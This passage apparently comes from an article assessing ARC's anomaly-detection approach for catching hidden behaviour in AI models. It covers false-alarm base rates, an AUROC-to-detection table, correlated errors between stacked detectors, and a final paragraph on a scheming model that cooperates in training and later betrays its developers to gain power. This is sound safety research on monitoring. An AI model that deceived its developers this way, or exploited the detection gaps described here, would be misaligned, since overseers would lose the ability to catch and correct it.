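None of these results gives the rate of false alarms at a fixed threshold, which is what matters when the real cases are rare. Suppose that one input in a million triggers the hidden behavior, and the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. A million inputs would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. In general, the number of false alarms for each real case caught is

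f × (1 − p) / (p × d)

where p is the frequency of the real cases, f the false-alarm rate and d the share of real cases that the detector catches. Keenan and colleagues mention a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs as one option, which would mean at least 50,000 false alarms per real case.

The table converts some AUROCs into detection rates, assuming that the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, especially at the extremes, so the rates are rough.

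| AUROC | Real cases caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms per catch | Real cases caught at 0.1% false alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 48% | 104,000 | 7% | 15,000 |
| 0.982 | 91% | 55,000 | 45% | 2,200 |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 50,000 | 90% | 1,100 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would miss more than half of the real cases at the stricter threshold. Reducing false alarms to one per real case would require a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and confirming that rate would require about three million trusted inputs without an alarm.

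Whether a thousand false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If the system only asks a person to confirm an action, developers might accept interrupting one request in a thousand. If a specialist has to investigate each alarm, a service that handles ten million requests a day would need 10,000 investigations a day to find at most ten real cases, though that is still a thousandth of the work of investigating every request.

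Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and passing the ones it flags to their slower, weight-based method. If two detectors each raise false alarms on 0.1% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag the same input only once per million inputs. But Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based detectors make very similar distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some of them, so adding a second one helps little. The weight-based method may be more independent, but Keenan and colleagues haven't yet measured by how much.

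False alarms would probably also be more common in use than on the trusted inputs, because harmless situations can be new too. A former ARC researcher who is pessimistic about the approach expects a detector guarding the diamond to raise an alarm whenever the robber brings an unfamiliar drill. Researchers could avoid this by defining normal processing more broadly, but the detector might then miss the case ARC most wants to catch.

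ARC hopes that a deceptive model's good behavior in training and its later betrayal would have detectably different causes. In training, its answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and that decision changes when it betrays its developers. The former ARC researcher doubts that the two causes are easy to tell apart, since a scheming model can be described as cooperating and betraying for the same reason, which is that each helps it gain power at the time.
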